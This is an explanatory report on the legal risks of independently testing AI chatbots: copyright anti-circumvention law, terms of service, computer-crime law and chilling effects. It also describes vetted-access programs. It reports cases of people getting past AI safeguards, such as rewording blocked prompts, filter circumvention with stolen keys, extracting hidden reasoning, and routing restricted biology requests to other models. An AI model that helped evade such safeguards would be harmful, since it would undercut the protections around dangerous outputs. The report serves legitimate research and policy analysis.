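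Perlmutter also had some sympathy for the companies. NTIA wanted an exemption that would have applied even without the operator's permission. She said she would have had serious reservations about that, because it would have meant approving researchers' use of other people's servers when they had no legal right to use them. Every prompt to a large AI model costs money to run. If thousands of unauthorized tests raised those costs, companies might cut back their free or cheap public services.

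### What the law could still cover

Breaking into a login system, for instance through a hidden back door, remains the clearest violation. The only hint that good-faith researchers might do this was the phrase "some other mechanism", which the academics put at the end of a list of ways to regain access after a suspension.

Age and identity checks, which have become more common since 2024, are harder to classify. Showing a passport looks much more like supplying information to open a lock than typing a question does. The cases on deception suggest that passing such a check with false details isn't circumvention, though it might well be illegal in other ways. A tester who tampered with the software that performs the check would be in a much weaker legal position.

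Section 1201 may matter most for AI that runs on a device rather than on a company's servers. Suppose a toy maker sells a talking doll with an encrypted language model inside, and a researcher wants to find out whether it gives girls and boys different career advice. The researcher can legally talk to the doll. But to run thousands of tests, they might want to copy the model out and decrypt it, and the Act counts decrypting a work without authority as circumvention. The exemption for security research might not help, because the study isn't about security. Perlmutter left devices out of her analysis because the supporters hadn't given her any examples of research on them.

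### The 2027 cycle

The next rulemaking that could grant an exemption is already under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office published its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. It received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and the Register intends to recommend all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew substantial opposition and will go through the full process again. The exemption for good-faith security research appears in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue until October 2030 if the Librarian agrees.

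The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, and the disputed one on medical devices, into ten classes. Its overview of the cycle lists only Class 8, on repair, so it is unclear from that document whether any other class covers AI research. Supporters must file evidence by December 7 and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due on March 22. New exemptions would take effect in October 2027.

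A three-year cycle suits this field poorly. The 2024 decision dealt with studies of GPT-4 and Bard, and anyone who missed the August deadline must wait for the following review. NTIA has said that the process may no longer balance the interests of copyright owners and lawful users well, partly because it can't respond quickly to new technology. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act on AI research, and that other agencies might already have the power to help.

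Based on the 2024 decision, supporters of AI research who try again would need to identify a particular lock, the copyrighted program or text it protects, and a research method that bypasses the lock rather than using the access it allows. They would also need an example of a project that someone dropped or cut back because of Section 1201, not only because a company might close the account. A request to study an encrypted model on a device the researcher owns would meet more of these conditions than another request about chatbot filters.

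## Breach of contract and computer-crime law

The Copyright Office's opinion doesn't protect a tester who breaks a contract or gains unauthorized access to a computer. Breach of contract is the more likely of the two, because red teamers often have to break the terms of service. Computer-crime law carries heavier penalties, but courts have become reluctant to apply it to people who only break a website's rules.

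### What the terms forbid during a test

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" and make no exception for research. A tester who rewords a blocked question to see whether the filter stops the new version seems to break this rule, even if the answer is harmless.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, bypassing includes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". The policy's examples are jailbreaking and prompt injection (inserting instructions into the text a model reads), but a plain request for something harmful might also count. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* apply the same policy to businesses.

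Some companies make exceptions. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the chatbot Grok, allows official red team members and anyone with written consent to bypass safeguards. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the company "may make exceptions" for scientific or educational reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This comes closest to a research exception, but Google decides when it applies. Researchers who don't ask beforehand may not find out whether their work qualifies until Google acts against their account.

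OpenAI also forbids users from trying to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services. Extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions might well break this rule, but an ordinary bias test shouldn't, because it records only the chatbot's answers.

OpenAI forbids using its chatbots' answers to develop competing models, while Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude's answers to train any AI model without permission. If a researcher trains a small program on 5,000 chatbot answers to recognize refusals, OpenAI's rule probably allows it because the program competes with neither company's products, but Anthropic's rule requires permission.

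### Limits on publishing results

Luma's *Terms of Service* for its video generator forbid users to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Cognition, an AI programming company, has almost the same ban in its *Enterprise Terms of Service* for business customers. Read literally, these clauses prohibit publishing a finding that a video generator shows nurses as women and surgeons as men, as well as a comparison of its speed with a rival's.

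In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids most terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or assessments of a product. It probably protects a researcher who signs up for Luma as an individual and accepts the standard terms, but it is less likely to help a company that negotiates a contract with Cognition.

Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use unfinished products only for evaluation and testing, and forbid them to "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without written permission. An auditor could therefore run a test but not publish the answers that support its findings. The ban does not apply to a long list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through Google's business platform.

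OpenAI's terms require users to follow its *Sharing & publication policy*. In that policy, OpenAI welcomes research on weaknesses, safety and bias, but says it may "take appropriate actions to protect our users" if a publication concerns security or misuse. It doesn't define those actions. It also tells people who post answers on social media not to share content that breaks its rules, so a researcher who posts a screenshot of a dangerous answer as a warning could break the policy.

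Anthropic's consumer terms don't mention benchmarks, but they forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to harm of any kind, "including reputational harms". An accurate but embarrassing audit could fall under that clause. Enforcing it against such an audit would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's request that users report biased or harmful answers, although a private report is less embarrassing for the company than a published one.

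### What a company can do about a breach

A company can close a tester's account without going to court. To win substantial damages, it would normally have to prove a loss, and answering a thousand prompts costs a large AI company very little. An injunction, a court order to stop, may be more useful to the company, because anyone who ignores one can be held in contempt.

In its consumer terms, Anthropic tries to make an injunction against a user easier to get. Users agree in advance that breaking the rules on use causes irreparable harm, and give up the right to oppose an injunction or to demand proof of actual damage. A judge doesn't have to accept that agreement, but a tester would start at a disadvantage. Users also promise to cover Anthropic's losses and reasonable legal fees if they break the terms. Anthropic limits its own liability to the greater of $100 or the user's last six months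 of payments.

Under OpenAI's terms, most disputes go to private arbitration, but the company can still ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse". The terms also require universities and other organizations to cover OpenAI's costs, as far as the law allows, if a third party brings a claim over their use of the service.

Lawsuits against researchers seem to be rare, although nobody appears to keep a count. There is no well-known case of a chatbot developer suing an outsider over a good-faith test. Longpre and colleagues report that AI auditors fear lawsuits, but the legal threats they describe come from social media and computer security.

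In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group had published reports on hate speech on X, and it later audited ChatGPT by posing as teenagers. X accused it of breaking X's terms of service by collecting posts automatically, and of violating computer-crime law by using another organization's login to a data service. X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it tens of millions of dollars. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

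### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking and covers almost every computer connected to the internet. The part most relevant to testers applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and obtains information by doing so. A first offense can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if, for example, the offender acted for financial gain. A company can also sue, usually if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year.

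Someone acts without authorization if they have no right to use the computer, like a stranger who logs in with an employee's stolen password. Someone exceeds authorized access if they are allowed to use the computer but obtain information on it that they aren't entitled to, like an employee who breaks into the payroll files.

For years, prosecutors and some courts also applied the second phrase to people who were allowed to see information but used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a license plate in exchange for about $5,000. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that Van Buren hadn't violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use that database. Justice Amy Coney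 Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down," meaning that a person either can or can't enter that part of the computer, and their reason for entering doesn't matter. She wrote that if breaking any computer-use policy were a crime, millions of otherwise law-abiding people would be criminals.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close off access or whether a ban in a contract is enough. If a contract is enough, a company could still argue that its terms put some of a chatbot's information off limits.

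A lower court had already considered a case much closer to AI testing. Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to register fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. They feared prosecution because the sites' terms forbade false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates held that breaking such terms didn't violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the planned research therefore wasn't a crime under that law.

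Their plan was much like a chatbot audit that registers accounts under invented identities, so the decision is encouraging for AI testers. But it came from a district court in Washington, D.C., and other courts don't have to follow it.

### Broken rules, bans and stolen passwords

After these cases, a tester who logs in to their own account and asks a forbidden question probably doesn't violate the CFAA. The company has accepted the login, and the tester, like Van Buren, is using that access for a purpose its owner dislikes. A company could argue that its filter is a closed gate in front of harmful answers, but a chatbot usually composes answers on request, so there may be no stored file for the filter to protect. The argument is stronger for hidden instructions, which are stored text that the company deliberately keeps from users.

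Returning after a ban is riskier. The leading case is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Power ran a website that combined people's accounts on different social networks, and it accessed Facebook with the users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses. The court held that breaking Facebook's terms would not by itself have violated the CFAA, but that Power accessed Facebook without authorization after receiving the letter.

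An email closing a tester's account could have the same effect, particularly if it tells them not to use the service again. The tester could argue that the company accepted the new login. That argument is strong under Section 1201 but weaker under the CFAA, where liability depends on whether the tester has permission. A tester who opens a second account the day after a ban can hardly claim to believe they still have the company's permission.

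Anthropic's usage policy explicitly forbids users to "circumvent a ban through the use of a different account", whether the account is new or already existed. It also forbids them to give a banned "person or entity" access. If Anthropic bans a whole laboratory, a student who finishes the lab's test from a personal account may be in breach.

Testing chatbots that work without a login carries less risk under computer-crime law. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), which involved a data company that had collected public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit found that the phrase "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to websites open to everyone. But the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. A tester could likewise defeat a hacking claim and still be liable for breach of contract.

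Using stolen credentials is the clearest violation, because the system's owner never gave the user permission. The CFAA has no exception for research, so even a tester who used a stranger's leaked access code to study racial bias would lack authorization.

### The promise not to prosecute

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition of such research, which Longpre and colleagues quote, resembles HackerOne's but covers only work on "a security flaw or vulnerability".

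A test of whether a chatbot gives Polish tenants worse advice doesn't look for a security flaw, so it falls outside that definition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that existing protections may not cover research on discrimination, inaccuracy, toxic language or sexual imagery.

Another part of the 2022 policy still helps bias researchers. Prosecutors aren't supposed to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. The department said, for example, that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental sites doesn't justify charges by itself. But it considers a person unauthorized once the owner has clearly withdrawn permission, for instance in a written demand to stop that the person received and understood. Bias researchers who return after a ban therefore can't rely on this part of the policy.

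The policy binds only federal prosecutors. Companies can still sue, and states have their own computer-crime laws. The Justice Department can also change the policy without Congress, so testers should check the current text in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy still listed the policy among researchers' protections after the copyright decision of October 2024. It also reported that the department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose flaws in AI.

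### The New York Times and OpenAI

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement and attached examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said that producing the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms. The Times's lawyers replied that the newspaper had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

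OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the lawsuit, not in a claim under the CFAA. Such a claim would probably have been weak after *Van Buren* if the prompts came from ordinary accounts. But an accusation of hacking can still worry researchers or university lawyers, even if the company never has to prove it in court.

OpenAI's better argument was that if the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts, its examples are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see copied articles. But the examples could still show that the model was able to reproduce the articles, which the Times could hardly have found out without trying.

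### Microsoft and the resale of stolen access

Microsoft brought a computer-crime claim in Virginia in December 2024 against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses members of altering AI services and reselling access to them, along with instructions for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The four named defendants live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025).

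Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes claims under the CFAA, Section 1201, and federal trademark and racketeering law. It also makes two claims under Virginia law, one for interfering with Microsoft's property and one for interfering with its contracts. Microsoft alleges that the defendants used access keys stolen from paying customers to make thousands of harmful images.

Red teamers and the Storm-2139 defendants both try to get past safeguards, but a red teamer normally uses their own account, pays for the prompts and reports the faults. Microsoft accuses the defendants of using other people's accounts and selling the result. The keys to those accounts are central to its hacking claim. Microsoft also sued three users who, as far as it could tell, had made no forbidden images, on the grounds that they too had gained unlawful access to its systems. That theory doesn't cover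 a researcher who logs in with their own key and rewords a prompt.

The Section 1201 claim could matter more to researchers. It relies mainly on the stolen keys, but Microsoft also alleges that the defendants gained unlawful access to parts of its software by getting around its content filters. The Copyright Office had rejected a similar idea about filters four months earlier. If a court accepted Microsoft's argument about filters, other companies could cite the ruling against testers who had stolen nothing.

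A judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company said was instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The order came in the first weeks of the case and didn't settle whether filters count as access restrictions. There seem to be no reports of a final judgment.

### When the output is a crime

Testers risk prosecution if they try to find out whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. US federal law forbids producing or possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that look almost exactly like photographs of real children, and has no general exception for research. Someone who possesses fewer than three images may have a defense if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but that defense doesn't cover making them. A prosecutor might treat even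 an unsuccessful request as an attempted crime.

The company's consent would not make the images legal, and a tester can't count on the company to keep the matter private. Anthropic reports such material, even when it is AI-generated, to the authorities, and SpaceXSI reports suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit. Neither company's published policy promises to treat researchers differently.

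Researchers can study part of the problem without generating any images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel relied largely on digital fingerprints of known images, and child-protection organizations confirmed many of the matches. This method can show that a model may have learned from illegal material, but not whether the model will generate more of it. It also requires access to the training data, which companies with closed models rarely give outsiders.

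In November 2025 the British government proposed changing its Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child abuse images. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The proposal would protect only authorized testers, not everyone who acts in good faith. Before starting such a test, a British academic or journalist would have to confirm that the power is in force and that an authorization covers them.

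## How much research is deterred

A tester may abandon a study for fear of a ban or a lawsuit, even if neither would have happened. No one seems to have measured how often this happens in AI testing. Good evidence shows that it happens in security and social media research, but most of that evidence comes from people who had already run into legal trouble.

### What counts as a chilling effect

The law scholar Jon Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe a chilling effect as people's tendency, when threatened, to "self-censor and restrain their activities for self-protection", according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech Extend Far Beyond Campus* (2026). In AI testing, the term covers research that people avoid, narrow or leave unpublished only because they fear a penalty.

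It is a chilling effect when a researcher cancels a chatbot audit after hearing that a colleague's account was banned during a similar one. It is not a chilling effect when a student drops an audit because the money ran out, or when a student's account is banned halfway through, since the company has then actually imposed the penalty.

| What the researcher does | Example | What outsiders can see |
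|---|---|---|
| Never begins the study | A student writes a thesis on translation instead of chatbot safety | Usually nothing |
| Avoids a subject | A team tests for rude answers but not for advice on self-harm | A paper that may not mention the gap |
| Moves to an open-weight model | A team tests a downloaded model instead of ChatGPT | A paper about a different system |
| Withholds or softens results | A team leaves its worst examples out | A milder paper, or none |
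| Shares results privately | A team emails its findings to a few friends | Nothing |

People also do most of these things for reasons other than fear. Longpre and colleagues point out that rigorous testing often requires word probabilities and a model that doesn't change, and that both are easier to get with a downloaded model. Some red teamers keep their prompts secret to prevent misuse. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026) withhold their raw attack data from the public because it is sensitive, but offer it to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams.

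### Why it is hard to measure

A study that never started leaves no published paper to count, and there may be no ethics application either. University ethics boards mainly review research on people, so a team that plans only to send prompts to a chatbot may not have to file one.

The people who gave up are also hard to find. Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample was skewed, because they talked to people who had chosen to do safety research and missed those who had chosen not to, lacked access or feared legal liability. This could make deterrence look rarer than it is. But Longpre and colleagues were also campaigning for protection for researchers, which could make it look more common.

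Researchers' motives are often mixed. A doctoral student might pick an open-weight model because it is free, because the supervisor knows it well and because nobody can ban them from it. A year later, the student may not know which reason mattered most. A researcher who had planned to open accounts under false names may prefer not to discuss the plan.

### What AI testers have reported

Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait until someone else has tested a system and then keep to the same limits. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and their peers. Some researchers choose milder attacks over more offensive or dangerous ones, or study text rather than images. Others show their results only to close contacts or delay publishing the most sensitive ones, partly because they don't know what companies and other researchers consider acceptable.

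These observations identify forms of deterrence that a count of cancelled projects would miss. But Longpre and colleagues don't say how many people they talked to, how many had dropped a study, or which studies those were.

In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed the open letter that accompanied the paper, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. They asked companies to protect independent testers. The number of signatures shows that many people in the field thought the problem was serious, but someone could sign without having abandoned a test, or even planned one.

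In a better-documented case, Feffer and colleagues studied how the wording of instructions to red teamers affects the harms they find. The team, which included four people from Google, asked several other companies for permission to attack their closed models and got no response. They left those models out and accepted a narrower study "rather than proceed without permission".

The researchers ran their main experiment on five open-weight models, with 22,500 attacks, and repeated it on a closed model they were authorized to test. The attacks succeeded less often on the closed model, but the main patterns were the same. Losing the other closed models may therefore have had little effect on their answer to the main question, though it would have mattered much more if they had wanted to compare the companies' products.

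Whether this was a chilling effect depends on the researchers' motive. They may have feared a ban, or they may have thought it wrong to attack a system without consent. Either way, the companies' silence narrowed the study, and standing permission for good-faith research would have removed the obstacle.

Counts of published work suggest that deterrence hasn't stopped outside testing in general. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 248 evaluations published after the models' release, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Outsiders alone produced 211 of them. Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 on a 0-to-3 scale for detail, compared with 0.77 for the reports developers published with their models.

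But many of the models were open-weight, and the search for outside papers included only peer-reviewed work, so it would have missed results that researchers kept to themselves. More popular models also seem to be studied more. A company's chatbot may have had few testers because the company is quick to ban them, or only because few people use the chatbot.

### Surveys and interviews in nearby fields

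Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI testers on how often fear of bans or lawsuits has changed their work, but researchers in nearby fields have answered similar questions.

In *Copyright's Obstacles to Quantitative Research*, Aufderheide, Butler and Anastacio surveyed and interviewed people who analyze large collections of text and data. Terms of use and anti-hacking law were among the obstacles that led them to change or delay studies, but so were high prices, which are unrelated to fear of legal consequences.

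Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover security. Forty-nine of the 112 (44 percent) said fear of threats had affected their work. One journalist who had never been threatened by criminals still avoided writing about certain groups. Yet 63 percent of those who had received a legal threat did not retract or change anything.

The 44 percent is a poor estimate for AI testing. Doe and Whittaker recruited people through social media and their own websites, and people with relevant experiences to report were more likely to respond. Their question also covered threats from criminals, which are a serious danger to people who investigate ransomware gangs but not to someone who tests a chatbot by asking it about rent. The survey also gives inconsistent figures for how many people had received legal threats. It reports half in one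 place and 69 percent in another, where it includes threats to employers.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026). Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the US and Britain who had experienced legal risk, along with eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades.

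*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some researchers had abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole areas of research, while others had carried on despite the risk. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group disclose.io, quotes a participant who cancelled a conference talk: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that."

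Some researchers found security flaws and kept them secret, which Pisaniello and colleagues call stockpiling. This leaves the flaws unfixed and makes the researcher a target for bribery. One researcher said a stranger had offered them a life-changing sum for the stockpile and their silence. An AI tester who found a way to make a chatbot leak personal data but was afraid to report it would similarly leave users exposed.

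These interviews show that legal risk has stopped projects. They can't show what share of projects it has stopped, because Park and Thomas chose people who had already experienced the problem. They also can't show how an AI company's terms affect a bias researcher today, since many of the incidents involved other technologies and some happened long before chatbots.

### What published studies can show

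The U.S. Copyright Office was not convinced that researchers were being deterred, partly because many studies of commercial chatbots had appeared without any reported trouble. Even after losing accounts at Midjourney, Reid Southen opened two more and finished the investigation. The Office noted that the article about the investigation didn't say that opening the new accounts had taken much time or money, or had limited the research.

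The published studies are good evidence that a determined researcher could test commercial systems in 2023 and 2024. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, because they don't include research that was abandoned or never started.

Suppose 100 teams plan to test closed chatbots. Sixty plan mild tests, with a 2 percent chance of losing an account, and 40 plan severe ones, with a 25 percent chance. If all 100 went ahead, about 11 would lose an account. If the risk deters all 40 teams with severe tests, the other 60 publish their work and about one of them reports a ban. A reader of those papers would think that testers are rarely banned, because the teams most likely to be banned never ran their tests.

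But the same 60 papers would also appear if only 60 teams had ever planned a test. Published studies are compatible with a great deal of deterrence or none, so a claim that there is a lot of it requires some evidence of the missing work. That evidence could be an early draft, an email to a university lawyer, or a published explanation of why a study left out a product, such as the one in Feffer and colleagues' paper.

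The researchers who asked for the copyright exemption had good reason to find an example of AI testing that Section 1201 had deterred, and they could have described one without naming anybody. They gave none, which counts against the claim that Section 1201 deterred much AI testing.

The silence in the 2024 proceeding is weaker evidence about deterrence in general. The Copyright Office accepted that account controls and rate limits had hindered some research. Park and Thomas later collected accounts of abandoned projects in confidential interviews, which a public legal proceeding doesn't allow. Some researchers may have stayed silent in 2024 because they couldn't speak confidentially.

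The interviews also give some support to NTIA's view that legal uncertainty itself burdens research. Several years after Section 1201 gained an exemption for security research, participants told Park and Thomas that it didn't always calm their fears. Even a well-reasoned, favorable legal opinion may therefore not fully reassure AI testers.

### Losing an account and being sued

Researchers often mention bans and lawsuits together, but the risks are very different. A ban is fairly likely and usually does little harm. A lawsuit could be ruinous, though it is unlikely.

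Suppose a tester faces a 10 percent chance of a ban that would cost $500 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $500,000. The expected cost of each is $50. A large company could treat the two risks as equal, but a doctoral student can recover from losing $500 and not from losing $500,000. The student might therefore accept the risk of a ban but still refuse to run the test because of the risk of a lawsuit.

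The discussions that Longpre and colleagues describe were largely about bans. Park and Thomas's interviewees said more about the law. They mentioned contract law most often, followed by the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and defamation.

This ranking doesn't show whether fear of account bans or fear of legal threats matters more, because breaking the terms of service can lead to either. A researcher who worries about "the terms" may have one or both in mind.

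The two fears can also affect different stages of a study. Fear of a ban is strongest during testing, when a tester may drop the harshest prompts to protect the account. Fear of a lawsuit can grow later, because a company can't claim defamation until someone else has read the report. A tester might therefore collect alarming results without hesitation and then not publish them.

Lawsuits and account bans also need different remedies, because a company can promise not to sue over the results without guaranteeing that researchers keep their accounts, or the reverse.

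Legal help can reduce the fear of a lawsuit even if the law stays the same. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often withdrew a threat as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher. Without a lawyer, even a baseless threat can be disruptive and expensive. Researchers can't always rely on their employer for legal help. A university's lawyers represent the university, and participants' experiences with them were more often bad than good.

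Evaluators who work inside AI companies may also hold back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that legal risk could lead them to test less or soften their conclusions, and it recommends legal protection within an agreed scope. The concern is reasonable, but the paper supports it only by argument and doesn't count how many reports were softened.

### Facebook and the New York University researchers

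Social media companies restricted independent research years before chatbots became popular. In one well-known case, Facebook cut off a research team without suing anyone.

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. In October 2020 Facebook told the team to stop, because its terms forbade automated collection. The team continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts.

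Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission, which had penalized it over privacy in 2019. An official at the commission replied publicly that the order didn't forbid good-faith research. Facebook did have a duty to protect privacy, particularly after a researcher's app passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the team said it collected data on ads, not on the volunteers' friends.

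When Facebook closed the New York University team's accounts, the researchers also lost access to tools they used for other work, including research on vaccine misinformation. A promise not to sue would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the account closures. AI testers who use one account for several projects face the same danger.

The case by itself shows only a penalty. It had a chilling effect if other researchers gave up their plans after seeing what happened. Longpre and colleagues cite reports that people who study social media fear such penalties, and that some have had accounts suspended or received letters demanding that they stop. According to *Above the Parapets*, legal risk is now growing fastest in social media research, as political hostility to it increases.

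The Facebook case is only partly comparable to AI. Researchers could learn which ads Facebook was running only by studying Facebook itself, whereas those with a general question about language models can often switch to an open-weight model. Deterrence then does less harm, because they can still answer the question. Studying ChatGPT itself is much closer to the Facebook case, and perhaps harder, because volunteers may be willing to share the ads they see, but many would hesitate to share their chatbot conversations.

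### How to find out

One way to measure deterrence is to see whether research increases after a company starts to protect testers. Suppose researchers publish 40 studies of company A's chatbot in the year before it adopts protections and 70 in the year after. Over the same period, studies of company B's chatbot rise from 50 to 65, though B's rules don't change. If studies of A had also grown by 30 percent, there would have been 52, so the protections would seem to have produced the other 18.

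That calculation could be badly wrong if researchers moved from B to A. Suppose ten of the new studies of A would otherwise have been about B. Without the protections, B would then have had 75 studies, a rise of 50 percent, and the same growth would have given A 60. The total would have been 135 with or without the protections, so they would have shifted research toward the company that treated testers better without adding any.

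Popularity is another problem, because if company A releases a much better model in the same month as its new policy, more people will want to study it even without the policy. Researchers would need to compare many companies that adopted protections at different times. They would also need to date each study by when the testing was done, since publication may take a year.

OpenAI extended its legal protection to some AI safety research in early 2024, after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper. Research before and after that change could be compared, but the scope of the extension was unclear, and interest in ChatGPT was growing quickly at the time. The safe harbor statement that HackerOne launched in January 2026 may offer a better test because many organizations can adopt it, on different dates. But the first to adopt it may already be the friendliest to researchers.

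A randomized trial would avoid that problem. A company, or several together, could invite research groups to propose tests, then randomly assign each group a promise not to sue, a promise to keep its accounts open, both, or neither. A year and a half later, an independent team would record which groups had started their proposed tests, which prompts they had dropped and what they had published. This would separate the effect of fearing a lawsuit from the effect of fearing a ban, which no existing study does.

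Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If 20 percent of unprotected groups and 40 percent of protected ones went ahead, about 80 groups of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If protection raised the share only to 30 percent, the trial would need about 290 of each.

Reaching people who had never thought of applying would require a survey of researchers in general, not only those who test AI. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* similarly used a national survey to study how government policies affect research. In a survey about AI, respondents could describe the last test of a commercial chatbot they had considered and say whether they ran it and, if not, why. Asking about one specific project would give a much better count of deterred research than asking whether people felt deterred.

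## Vetted access programs and the problem of telling researchers from abusers

Companies could remove much of this deterrence by exempting researchers from their restrictions, but they would first have to identify the researchers. A red teamer and an abuser can send the same prompts from the same kind of account, and both can say they are doing research. Companies have mainly responded by approving certain people in advance and loosening the restrictions only for them.

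### Why companies don't take a tester's word

A prompt shows what its sender wants, but often not why. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a rival laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign to copy the model. An academic measuring how well Claude protects its reasoning might send much the same requests and then write a paper, and Anthropic would see the difference only afterwards.

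Anyone can claim to be a researcher, and even a good record can mislead. Anthropic describes a criminal who stole companies' data, extorted them, and claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. An applicant who listed those payments could pass for an experienced security researcher.

Vetting mistakes do more harm as models improve. According to Anthropic, tests clearly showed that its 2025 models couldn't give an expert meaningful help with dangerous biology, but it can no longer say that of its current ones.

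Testing also uses computing that the company pays for. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning through 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. An audit of 30,000 prompts is about 5,000 times smaller, so its cost alone is a poor reason to block it. But an audit spread over 20 accounts with invented names can look like the start of a copying campaign, and the company has to decide whether to block the accounts before it knows how many prompts they will send.

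### The scientists who hid their location

Anthropic's best evidence for its caution is a set of five cases involving working scientists. In one, from May 2026, its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military institute.

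Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their traffic through the US to hide its origin. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days. The operator later changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models from other companies.

Another scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, using a US server and an anonymous email address. Filters on the stronger models limited the scientist to two older ones, which Anthropic says gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen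 one.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or poisons. The filter mostly let this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it targets known weapons rather than new compounds. One scientist told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic banned accounts in these cases but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because of this uncertainty about their intent.

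Hiding a location is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because a scientist in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude. The vague progress reports are more suspicious, though a scientist might keep them vague to protect an unpublished discovery. Outsiders can't judge for themselves because Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and most of the biological details.

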